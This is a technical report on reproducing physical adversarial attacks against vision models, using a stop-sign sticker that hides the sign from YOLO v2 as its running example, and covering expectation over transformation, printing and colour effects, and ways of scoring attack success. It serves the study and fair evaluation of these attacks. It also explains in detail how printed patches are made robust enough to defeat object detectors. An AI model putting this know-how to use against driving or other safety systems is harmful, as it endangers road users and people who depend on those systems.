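# Reproducing physical adversarial attacks across printers, cameras and lighting

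## What a physical attack claims and what it means to reproduce it

A physical adversarial attack is an attempt to make a computer vision model misread a scene by placing an object in it, usually a printed pattern such as a sticker, a poster or a shirt. It builds on the adversarial example, an input altered by computation to make a model give a wrong output. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likens such inputs to optical illusions for machines. In most of this research, the input is an image file, and the attacker may change any pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. After a decade of work on defences, Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still describe the networks in self-driving cars as vulnerable.

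Printed patterns are rarely invisible. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* that they need much stronger alterations than attacks on digital image files do, because a camera has to pick them up from a distance and in changing light. A pattern that fills only one region, so that someone can print it and place it in a scene, is usually called an adversarial patch.

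This report uses one such patch as its running example. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) printed a computed pattern, cut two rectangular bars from it and stuck them (together, "the sticker") on a real stop sign. They filmed the sign, starting from 30 feet away and continuing until it left the frame, and ran the object detector YOLO v2 on the video. Indoors, YOLO v2 detected no stop sign in 210 of 247 frames.

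A classifier returns one label for a whole image. A detector also locates objects, so it returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and computes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it multiplies the probability that the box contains any object by the probability of the most likely class, and discards the box if the product is below a confidence threshold. To hide a stop sign, the sticker has to push every box that might report one below that threshold, wherever the sign is in the frame. The tester chooses the threshold, and this choice can change how many detections are counted. If the highest-scoring box gives a probability of 0.5 for an object and 0.6 for a stop sign, the product is 0.30, which counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.25 but a miss at 0.8.

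The attacker's access to the model matters too. Eykholt and colleagues computed the sticker with full access to YOLO v2, which makes it a white-box attack. They then ran their videos through Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design that they had not used to compute the sticker. This second test is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the pattern on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, hoping that the two share weaknesses. The meaning of these terms varies between papers. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, classify transfer attacks as "grey-box", while Wei and colleagues keep that word for an attacker who knows a model's structure but not its parameters, so it is safer to check what the attacker had access to than to rely on the label.

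So the claim about the sticker is fairly narrow. One detector, at one threshold, missed a full-size stop sign with these two bars on it in 210 of 247 frames of an indoor approach. Concluding from this that stickers can blind self-driving cars requires a long inference.

### From the file to the model's pixels

The sticker starts as a file of exact pixel values. The detector receives different pixel values after the sticker has gone through the print-and-capture chain. Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor and attacking the model. A retest requires dividing the manufacturing and capture stages into smaller steps.

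The attack is first printed, but a printer can reproduce only a limited set of colours, its gamut, and often prints even those inaccurately. Eykholt and colleagues therefore added a penalty on unprintable colours, the non-printability score, to their optimisation. Printing software can also change the size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used an office printer that by default scaled every page to fit the sheet. This did no harm in their set-up, but a sticker printed too small covers less of the sign.

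The strength and colour of the light then shift every value in the pattern, and on glossy paper its direction adds highlights that are not in the file. The lens blurs whatever is out of focus and may bend straight lines near the edge of the picture. Each sensor pixel averages the light that falls on it, so fine detail disappears as the camera moves back, and the electronics add noise. The camera's image signal processor turns the raw readings into an ordinary picture by setting the white balance and contrast, removing noise, sharpening edges and often compressing the result as a JPEG. Finally, software crops or resizes the picture to the model's input size. These steps also affect one another. For instance, automatic exposure responds to the whole scene, so the same sticker under the same lamp can come out darker in front of a white wall.

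Some of these changes undo far more attacks than others. Kurakin and colleagues applied them one at a time, in software, to adversarial versions of 1,000 images and measured the share of attacks each one undid, which they call the destruction rate. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks from two of their three methods and fewer than 20% from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of the attacks from the methods that work in many small steps. These attacks were faint alterations spread over whole images, so the figures do not apply to a bold sticker, but fine detail is probably fragile there too. Eykholt and colleagues found that their early patterns came out pixelated and lost strength with distance. They switched to a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away.

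### Five meanings of "reproducing"

The result depends on the whole chain from printer to camera as well as on the model, so two teams can both say they tried to reproduce the sticker even though they did quite different things.

| What the second team does | What it keeps | Where a failure would point |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the test with the same print and rig | Everything it can | Chance, or a condition that nobody recorded |
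| Prints the same file on another printer | File, camera, light, model | Colour, sharpness or size of the print |
| Captures the same print with another camera or light | Print, model | Lens, sensor, processing or illumination |
| Recomputes the pattern from the paper and code | The method, and ideally the model | A missing setting, or a lucky first run |
| Attacks another model | Print, and possibly the footage | A pattern that suits only the first model |

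Even simple repeats of an attack can give different results. In a side experiment, Eykholt and colleagues put copies of a different sticker, meant to make YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs, on a cupboard and an office wall. YOLO v2 detected a false stop sign in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They attribute the variation to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement. A single video might have given a result at either end of that range.

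There are no counts for the stop-sign sticker on another printer, but that test could fail even if a plain repeat worked. The first team could test its own print again and still get about 85%. The second team could print the same file on a printer that renders a saturated red as a dull one, and find that the detector recognises the sign. Both results could be correct. Colour accuracy can also vary between prints from the same machine, as Athalye and Sutskever (2017) report for their 3D printer in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

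The sticker was less effective outdoors, where YOLO v2 missed the sign in 146 of 230 frames (63.5%), compared with 85.0% indoors. The background changed along with the lighting, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of light.

Another model, Faster R-CNN, missed the sign in 146 of 248 indoor frames (58.9%) and 47 of 249 outdoor frames (18.9%). Transfer would look like a partial success if tested only in the laboratory and close to a failure if tested only in the street. Eykholt and colleagues say they gave the same videos to YOLO v2, but the frame totals do not match, and they do not explain why. They also give no count for the bare sign, so we cannot tell how many of the 47 outdoor misses the sticker caused. The Faster R-CNN implementation also had a default threshold of 80%, far above the setting for YOLO v2, and a higher threshold produces more misses with or without an attack.

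Unlike the other forms of reproduction, recomputing the pattern produces a different sticker. The optimisation places and rotates the sign at random as it runs, so a second run may end in a different pattern. The paper also gives two thresholds for YOLO v2, describing 25% as the default and 0.1 as the value used in the experiments, so a team working from the text has to choose between them. If the team's new sticker fails, the original print may still work. Conversely, a recomputed sticker may succeed even if no copy of the original works when made on another printer, which would reproduce the method but not the published pattern's effect.

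### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

The early literature on physical attacks contains a sharp disagreement, much of which came from teams testing different things.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google Brain and OpenAI, began this line of work by printing altered photographs on paper and photographing them with a phone. They used ordinary indoor light and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let software flatten the photo and crop each picture to its original square. They then gave the pictures to Inception v3, an image classifier to which they had full access. Their simple one-step attack changed pixel values by up to 16 levels out of 255. The classifier correctly labelled 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of their photos, against 79.8% of the photos of clean images, so printing and photographing did not weaken the attack. A more refined attack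 took many small steps towards the label that the model rated least likely. It cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files, but accuracy on the photos was 60.0%, against 71.1% for clean images. Each figure is based on about 100 images. The team also showed that printed examples changed the labels in a phone app running a different model, but gave no counts.

The QR codes had removed most of the effect of distance and angle from the experiment. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested attacks with those effects included, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed 100 clean and attacked stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At 0.5 m, an earlier version of YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and only 29% of those carrying an attack computed in small steps. At 1.5 m the figures were 28% and 27%, so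 the attack made almost no difference. They also fixed posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one case YOLO mistook an attacked sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest.

The paper's title claimed more than its data supported. At 1.5 m the detector missed 72% of the clean signs, so an attack had few detections left to suppress. Patterns computed against a separate sign classifier became more effective with distance, though the test used only 30 signs. YOLO detected 47% of the signs carrying these patterns at 0.5 m, compared with 67% of clean signs, and 7% at 1.5 m, compared with 30%. Lu and colleagues attributed the increase to the attack's coarser pattern. They also acknowledged that they had tested angle only in a simple way, and that an attack had wasted effort on outputs irrelevant to stop signs. Most importantly,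 none of their methods optimised a pattern for more than one view.

About a week later, Athalye (2017) addressed that last gap in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a reply posted on OpenAI's website. The post confirmed that naive attacks fail but disagreed about whether a better one was possible. Inception v3 labelled an ordinary adversarial image of a cat as a desktop computer, but went back to "tabby cat" after a zoom of 1.002. An image optimised over many random zooms, rotations and shifts stayed adversarial under all of them.

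The reply concerned a classifier, however, while the Illinois trials had used a detector. In October the Illinois group pressed this point using the work of another team, which included Eykholt and Evtimov. That team had made stop signs that a sign classifier misread, and it shared its full-resolution videos. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that footage, and both detected the signs well. Because the footage was the same, only the model and the way the picture reached it had changed, not the print, camera or lighting. The original team had cropped each sign out of the frame and shrunk it to 32 × 32 pixels, and Lu and colleagues argued that a tight crop removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector draws boxes that sit a little off the object, so a pattern has to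 work at many offsets. Lu and colleagues published stills and videos without counts, on the grounds that the effect was too strong to need a significance test. Their result does not refute the original claim, which was about the classifier.

By December the sceptics had developed their own attack, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They computed three stop-sign patterns from frames of several videos, with Faster R-CNN as the target. When they pasted the patterns digitally into footage, the detector found the sign in 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 images. When they printed the patterns and put them on a real sign, it found the sign in 121 of 185, 86 of 201 and 78 of 209. It detected an ordinary sign standing nearby in 151 of 205 images, and only the third and most extreme pattern reduced detection much by comparison. The comparison is rough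 because the ordinary sign was 20 inches across and the attacked sign was 30. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign succeeded only occasionally, even when applied digitally.

The 2018 sticker therefore did to YOLO v2 what Lu and colleagues had largely failed to do to their own target, Faster R-CNN. Against Faster R-CNN, the sticker hid the sign outdoors in fewer than one frame in five. Both sides of the dispute were partly right, since attacks on detectors proved possible but remained sensitive to conditions.

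### Expectation over transformation

The method behind the OpenAI reply is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye and Sutskever state as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\max_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(\hat{x}))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}$ is the altered image the attacker is looking for. The attacker's target label is $\hat{y}$, and the model gives it probability $P(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$. The transformation $t$ is a random change to the image, such as a particular zoom and rotation, which the attacker draws from the distribution $T$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The constraint limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$.

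The ordinary attack is the special case in which the only $t$ leaves the image unchanged. To solve the EOT version, the attacker draws a handful of transformations at each step, computes how the pixels should change to raise the log-probability under each one, averages those changes and moves $\hat{x}$ a little in that direction. The logarithm heavily penalizes views where the target probability is low. An image with a target probability of 0.9 in one view and 0.01 in another has a mean log-probability of about −2.36. An image with 0.4 in both scores higher, at about −0.92, although its average probability is lower.

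The objective averages only over $T$, so nothing in the optimisation keeps the pattern working under conditions outside $T$. Athalye and Sutskever show this with the cat, which they try to get classified as an oil filter at every zoom from 1× to 5×. The ordinary attack works only at 1×. A version optimised for 1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5× works at those five zooms but fails at points in between. Only the version that samples the whole range works throughout it.

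In the final version of their paper, the target is a solid object, and each transformation renders it from a random viewpoint. The aim was to make the classifier label a 3D-printed turtle "rifle" and a 3D-printed baseball "espresso". Of 100 photographs of the turtle, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and got 2 right. For the baseball, it labelled 59 "espresso", gave 31 another wrong label and got 10 right. The baseball's success rate is 59% if only the chosen label counts and 90% if any error does. The photographer walked around the objects instead of drawing viewpoints at random, so the percentages describe only those photographs of those two prints.

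For a retest, the ranges in $T$ matter more than the counts. For the printed objects, they included any rotation, overall brightness multiplied by 0.5 to 2, and each colour channel multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 as a crude allowance for printing error. Camera distance ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the simulation's units, a ratio of 1.2, whereas the far camera in the Illinois trials stood three times as far away as the near one. A turtle that fails at three times the original distance, or when made on a printer that halves the red channel, would not contradict the paper, which offers no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. The attacker can't simply sample every condition, because a wider distribution makes it harder to find one pattern that works across it within the limit $\varepsilon$.

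The sticker also has a limit of this kind. In early trials, Eykholt and colleagues' patterns failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image, and the team fixed this by drawing random positions and rotations during the optimisation. They don't describe a similar step for signs cut off by the border of the image. In their videos, the detector very often found the stop sign again once the sticker began to leave the frame, which happened at the end of every approach. A second team that stopped filming a moment earlier would probably measure a higher success rate with the same print.

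## Choosing the measure of success

Two teams can disagree about the same footage because there are several ways to turn a video into a score. An invented test shows how much the choice matters. A car drives towards a stop sign with a sticker on it, and the car's camera records 100 frames between 30 m and 5 m from the sign. The driver repeats the approach without the sticker, and the testers pair frames from the two videos by distance. They count the sign as found when the detector's confidence is at least 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, confidence is constant within each stretch of road. Sixty of the frames fall between 10 m and 5 m because the car has slowed to a crawl.

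| Frames | Distance | Confidence, bare sign | Confidence, sign with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 30–25 m | 0.30 (missed) | 0.20 (missed) |
| 11–40 | 25–10 m | 0.80 (found) | 0.30 (missed) |
| 41–100 | 10–5 m | 0.90 (found) | 0.55 (found) |

Suppose the original paper claimed that its sticker hides the sign more than half the time. The new footage can support or contradict that claim, depending on the calculation:

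| What the testers calculate | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all frames | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Success rate over frames where the detector finds the bare sign | 30 of 90 | 33% |
| Best run of 30 consecutive frames | 30 of 30 | 100% |
| Average success over distance, 25 m to 5 m | 15 m of 20 m | 75% |
| Share of digital successes lost in the physical test | 45 of 75 | 60% |
| Fall in mean confidence | 0.87 to 0.47 | 0.40 |
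| Average precision, with every box kept | 1.00 to 1.00 | No change |

All of these results are correct, but a reader who sees only the words "success rate" can't tell which of the first four the testers calculated.

### Which frames count

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of eligible trials in which the model fails under attack:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} f_i$$

Here $A$ is the set of eligible frames, $|A|$ is their number, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model fails in frame $i$ and 0 otherwise.

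Frames 1 to 10 of the invented test don't belong in $A$ because the detector misses the sign in them even without the sticker. Counting them raises the ASR from 33% to 40%, and a sign with no sticker would score 10%. By the same method, an unaltered sign in the Illinois trials of 2017 would have scored 72% at 1.5 m.

Published papers differ in which frames they count. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) counts a misread sign as a success only if the classifier reads the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. Eykholt and colleagues, in their test of the stop-sign sticker, divided by all frames. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did the same in *Seeing isn't Believing*, where they put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it with phones. At 20 to 25 m, their stickers hid the sign from the detector YOLO v3 in 89% of frames, averaged over four angles.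 An appendix shows that YOLO v3 also missed the bare sign at that distance in 7% to 28% of frames, depending on the angle, or about 15% on average. Excluding that share from both the successes and the total lowers the ASR to about 87%. The correction is small because the attack was strong. With the same 15% of ineligible frames, an uncorrected rate of 30% would fall to about 17%.

The tester also has to decide which detector errors count as a successful attack. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) describes a video in which the detector Faster R-CNN labelled an altered stop sign correctly in one frame, labelled it a person in 190 and detected nothing in 214. The attack succeeded in 404 of the 405 frames if the goal was to hide the stop sign, but in only 190 (47%) if the goal was to have it labelled a person. *DARTS* (2018), a study of altered traffic signs, divides the number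 of misclassified frames by the number in which a sign was detected. Applied to this video, that measure would exclude the 214 frames without a detection and give a success rate of 190 out of 191.

For detectors, the position of the box also matters. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the IoU between the predicted and true boxes falls below a set threshold. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) counts an attack as failed if the boxes overlap at all, on the grounds that a detector that perceives part of a pedestrian has still detected the pedestrian. An attack that leaves a box around only a person's legs could therefore succeed under the first rule and fail under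 the second.

When no frame is eligible, the ASR is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Reporting it as zero would imply that the attack was tested on eligible frames and always failed, and would make a model too weak to find the object look perfectly robust. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, met this case when testing patterns for vehicle roofs on simulated aerial images. One of their models, CLIPSeg, locates objects that match a text prompt. With the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", it located none of the vehicles well enough to make them eligible, so they left that row out of their results. With "a car", it located enough of them to give an ASR. The ASR for the first 10 frames of the invented test, taken alone, is also undefined, though a tester who divided by all frames would report 100%.

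A related trap lies in measures that count objects instead of frames. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, compared each image that carried their adversarial patch with the same image carrying a plain white one. Their ASR is the average over images of

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{N_{\text{adversarial}}}{N_{\text{white}}}\right)$$

where each $N$ is the number of objects that the detector finds. The formula has no value for an image in which the detector finds nothing beside the white patch. It also ignores gains. If the detector finds two objects in each of two white-patch images, then one and three in the adversarial versions, the total has not changed, but the ASR is 25%.

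### What printing and photographing destroy

An attack can fail in a physical test because it was weak to begin with or because printing and photographing weakened it. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to measure the second effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{\text{adv}})}\,C(T(X^k_{\text{adv}}))}{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{\text{adv}})}}$$

$X^k$ is a clean image file, $X^k_{\text{adv}}$ is its adversarial version, and $T$ stands for printing and photographing. $C$ is 1 if the model gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, and a bar over $C$ swaps these values. The denominator counts the images that the model labels correctly as clean files and wrongly as adversarial files. The numerator counts how many of those it labels correctly once the adversarial version is printed and photographed.

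In the invented test, the team also pastes the sticker digitally into the bare-sign video, and the detector misses the sign in 75 frames, from 11 to 85. The printed sticker works in 30 of those frames and fails in 45, so the destruction rate $d$ is 60%. This rate doesn't measure how often the attack works overall. An attack that fools the model with only two files out of 100, and still fools it with both after printing, has a destruction rate of zero.

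The destruction rate can also show losses that don't appear in accuracy. With Kurakin and colleagues' strongest one-step attack, the classifier was almost exactly as accurate on the photographs as on the files, but the destruction rate was 12.5%, which means that one in eight of the attacks that worked as files failed when photographed. Accuracy hardly changed because photography also caused new errors. On clean images, photography lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 79.8%.

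Each of their experiments used 102 images, either chosen at random or preselected. Random selection estimates how often an attack succeeds when the attacker can't choose the picture the model will see. For the preselected sets, they kept only images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, with the right label absent from its top five guesses. The classifier's top guess also had to have a probability of at least 0.8. Preselection estimates how often an attack succeeds when the attacker can try many files and print only the promising ones. The table gives the destruction rate for random images, then for preselected ones.

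| Largest change per pixel (of 255) | One step | Many small steps away from the true label | Many small steps towards the least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% / 5.1% | 40.4% / 60.0% | 72.2% / 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% / 14.6% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 86.3% / 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 90.3% / 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% / 49.5% | 71.7% / 80.8% | 82.1% / 93.1% |

At every strength, preselection helped the one-step attack and hurt both many-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the many-step methods often reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that are lost when the image is photographed. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but all eight many-step comparisons go in the same direction. An attacker who picks the most confident digital results may therefore get the most fragile ones. A retest on random images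 can't check a result from preselected images, or vice versa.

The formula's weakness is that it checks the clean file but not the clean photograph. In the preselected one-step experiment at strength 16, the classifier mislabelled 18.2% of the clean photographs, so some of the 94.9% of attacks that "survived" may have done so because of a bad photograph. A retest can remove this doubt by also requiring a correct label on the clean photograph. Retesters should also report how many photographs they discarded. Kurakin and colleagues dropped any photograph in which their software could not find all four corner markers, typically losing 3% to 6% of the images.

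The destruction rate also depends on how an error is defined. Throughout the table, an attack counts as destroyed when the right label returns to first place. If a return to the top five is enough, the rate for the preselected one-step attack at strength 8 rises from 14.6% to 70.8% on the same photographs. Lu and colleagues measured the destruction rate for their printed stop signs at each distance and found that it was high in most cases and higher from farther away.

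### Falls in confidence and average precision

ASR reduces each frame to a yes or a no. In frames 41 to 100 of the invented test, the sticker cuts the detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.55, but the detector finds the sign every time, so those frames add nothing to the ASR. A measure that keeps this information is the mean fall in confidence:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\left(s_i^{\text{clean}} - s_i^{\text{adv}}\right)$$

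where $s_i$ is the confidence in frame $i$. Over the 90 eligible frames, $\Delta$ is 0.40.

Real patterns also produce near misses. In *ShapeShifter*, one printed sign went undetected from 10 feet, straight on, but from 15 feet the detector still called it a stop sign with a confidence of 0.31. That counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. The first patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed never brought confidence below their threshold of 0.5, so the detector still found every object. At that threshold, a patch that lowers confidence to 0.51 gets the same ASR as one that does nothing.

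*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over video frames do not allow a fair comparison of patches, and instead uses the average of each frame's highest detection score. This average works well for ranking patches on one rig with one detector, but it does not show how often an attack succeeds. In the invented test, the sticker lowers mean confidence to 0.47, below the threshold, yet the detector still finds the sign in two thirds of the eligible frames.

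Mean average precision (mAP), the usual summary of a detector's accuracy, is harder still to interpret as a measure of attack success. For one class of object, testers rank all the detector's boxes by confidence and go down the list. At each point they calculate precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$, and mAP is its mean over $K$ classes:

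$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr \qquad\qquad \mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{AP}_k$$

AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so an attack can lower every score without changing AP. In the invented test, suppose the detector draws one well-placed box per frame, even at low confidence, and no false ones. Precision is then 1 at every rank, with or without the sticker, and AP stays at 1.00. If the testers discard boxes below 0.5 before ranking, the sticker lowers AP from 0.90 to 0.60. In a detector with 80 classes, a fall of that size for stop signs alone would lower mAP by less than half a percentage point. So mAP suits claims about a detector's accuracy across a large set of images and reveals little about one sign on one road. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* abandons mAP for a similar reason, because missing even one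 pedestrian is dangerous.

### The best run of frames

A vehicle does not need to lose a sign for the whole approach to be in danger, and some studies therefore look for the worst stretch. The best-window score is the highest success rate in any $n$ consecutive frames:

$$f_{\text{succ}}^{\max(n)} = \max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{i+j}$$

In the invented test, the attack fails in 60 of the 90 eligible frames, but the score is still 100% for $n = 30$. On the same frames, the score is 50% for $n = 60$ and 33% for $n = 90$.

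Zhao and colleagues measured success both over all frames and over the best window of 100 frames, about 3.3 seconds of video. Outdoors, three of their four sticker styles hid the sign from YOLO v3 in over 50% of all frames and in over 93% of frames in the best window. They searched for that window only at distances above 10 m, where hiding the sign was easier than at close range.

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of score for a patch that works only while a sound signal disturbs the camera's image stabilisation and blurs the picture. One version, meant to make Faster R-CNN detect a stop sign that wasn't there, scored 100% for 50 frames, 90% for 100 and 64% for 150. The clips ran to about 300 frames. The best 150 frames contain 96 successes, and the remaining 150 can contain at most 96 more, so the success rate over the whole clip is between about 32% and 64%. Someone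 who reported only the 50-frame score could describe the same attack as fully successful.

The effect of $n$ also depends on speed. Zhu and colleagues attribute their lower 150-frame scores at 15 km/h to capturing fewer frames. Each approach covered about 14 m, or roughly 100 frames at that speed and 30 frames a second, so a 150-frame window would not fit. Setting the window in seconds or metres avoids part of this problem, but the tester still has to choose its length before seeing the footage, because otherwise they could shorten it until the score reached 100%.

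### Averages over a range of views

Counting frames gives the most weight to the distances where the camera spends the most time. In the invented test, the camera moves slowly over the last 5 m, so two thirds of the eligible frames come from there, and the sticker fails in all of them. If every metre from 25 m to 5 m counts equally, the sticker works over 15 of the 20 m and scores 75%.

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, defined a measure of this kind, the mean attack success over transformations (mAST):

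$$\mathrm{mAST} = \frac{1}{M\,(b-a)}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\int_a^b S_j(x)\,dx$$

Here $x$ is the varying condition, such as angle or distance, which runs from $a$ to $b$. $M$ is the number of target labels, and $S_j(x)$ is the success rate at setting $x$ of the patch meant to produce label $j$. In a physical test, an average over evenly spaced settings replaces the integral. With one target, as in the invented test, only the average over settings remains.

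A patch's average success across angles can hide the angles at which it fails. Lennon and colleagues pasted patches for 15 target labels into photographs at simulated angles and grouped the labels by how well their patches worked. In the middle group, patches optimised for sideways turns of up to 60° averaged 0.47 over all the turns tested. Patches optimised for every rotation in the plane of the picture, as a steering wheel turns, averaged 0.49 over a full circle. Despite the similar averages, success with sideways turns dropped to zero by about 70° in almost every case, whereas success with in-plane rotation stayed between about 0.4 and 0.8 at every angle.

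The score depends on the limits $a$ and $b$ as well as the patch. For sideways turns, the best group of labels scored 0.52 over a range of 180°. Almost nothing worked beyond 70°, so stopping the test there would have raised the score to about 0.67. The choice of labels also matters, since the worst group scored only 0.07. *AdvScene* (2026) reports success rates for separate groups of views instead of a single average, and notes that difficult views can cause failures even without a patch.

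### Matching the measure to the claim

For a claim about one photograph, such as a picture that someone uploads to a website, the appropriate measure is the attack success rate (ASR) over separate photographs whose clean versions the model gets right. The tester has to say who chose the images. If the tester also fed the same files directly to the model, the destruction rate is worth adding because it shows whether a poor result came from the print and the camera or from the attack itself.

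For a camera stream, the main figure should be the attack success rate (ASR) over all eligible frames of the approach, with the start and end points fixed beforehand. A best-window score can be reported too if the window's length matches the time that the next stage of the system needs. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports both the frame-level success rate and the length of unbroken runs of successful frames. The run lengths help distinguish one long failure from many brief ones. Neither measure is enough to establish that a car would run a stop sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested five attacks with an average frame-level success rate of about 45%, and none caused a stop-sign violation at common speeds.

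If the claim covers a range of distances or angles, the tester should report the attack success rate (ASR) and the number of eligible trials at each setting, and mark the ASR as undefined where there were no eligible trials. An mAST score can summarise the ASRs if the tester reports its limits alongside it and every setting in the range has a defined ASR.

Someone retesting a published attack should start with the original measure, even if it is a poor one, and then apply a better one to the same footage. Switching from the attack success rate in the best 50-frame window to the rate across all eligible frames may reduce the result from 100% to 33%, even with the same printer, camera and lighting.

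## Printing the pattern

If an attack fails, the tester can't tell from footage of the stop sign whether the cause was a bad print, poor light or a different lens, so the tester should check the print on its own before filming.

### From colour values to ink

A file stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue light. Most printers use cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink or toner, so software has to convert the pixel values into amounts of ink or toner. It does this with a device profile, a table that links mixtures of ink to the colours they produce on one printer with one kind of paper. The software works out which colour the file's numbers stand for, usually under a common standard called sRGB, and looks up the mixture that comes closest.

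A printer cannot reproduce colours outside its gamut, which often include strong greens and blues that look ordinary on a screen. A setting called the rendering intent determines how the software replaces them. Under a colorimetric intent, the software leaves printable colours alone and moves each unprintable one to the edge of the gamut. Under a perceptual intent, it compresses the whole range to preserve the relations between colours, which also alters colours the printer could have matched.

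The choice of rendering intent can change an adversarial attack. Suppose two neighbouring areas of a sticker are different greens, both too saturated for the printer to reproduce. A colorimetric intent may print them as the same green, removing the edge between them. A perceptual intent probably keeps the edge but weakens contrast across the whole sticker. The same file, printer and paper would then produce two different patterns. Software can also convert the colours twice, once in the application and once in the printer driver, which produces a third pattern.

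The gamut also depends on the paper. The paper's own white is the lightest colour in the print, and matt paper usually gives weaker blacks and duller colours than glossy paper with the same ink. Glossy paper and laminate film also add highlights, so retesting a matt print on glossy paper changes both the colours and the glare.

Printing also removes fine detail. Most printers make intermediate tones by halftoning, which means printing tiny dots of full-strength ink with gaps between them. If a printer places 600 dots per inch and builds each tone from an 8 × 8 block of dots, each block is about 0.34 mm wide. When an image 299 pixels wide is printed 5 cm across, each pixel is 0.17 mm wide, so each block covers four pixels and the print can't keep their separate values. Ink also spreads on the paper, which enlarges the dots, darkens the middle tones and softens edges.

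The effect of ink spread depends on how much detail the camera can resolve. Shrestha and colleagues designed their vehicle decals as 2 m squares divided into 256 × 256 elements, each about 8 mm wide. At the intended camera height, one pixel covers 5.6 cm of roof, or about seven elements in each direction. Ink that spreads by a fraction of a millimetre makes no difference at that resolution, but it could make a large difference to a faint pixel-by-pixel alteration photographed from close up.

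### The non-printability score

The penalty on unprintable colours in the stop-sign sticker's optimisation was the non-printability score (NPS). Sharif and colleagues introduced it in 2016, when they printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues state the formula in the supplement to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018):

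$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta) = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} \lvert \hat{p} - p' \rvert$$

Here $P$ is a list of printable colours, $R(\delta)$ is the set of distinct colours in the pattern $\delta$, and $\lvert \hat{p} - p' \rvert$ is the distance between two colours as points in red-green-blue space. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies its distances to all the colours on the list. If the colour is on the list, one distance is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds no penalty. Otherwise the product is positive, and the optimiser can lower it by moving the colour towards a listed one.

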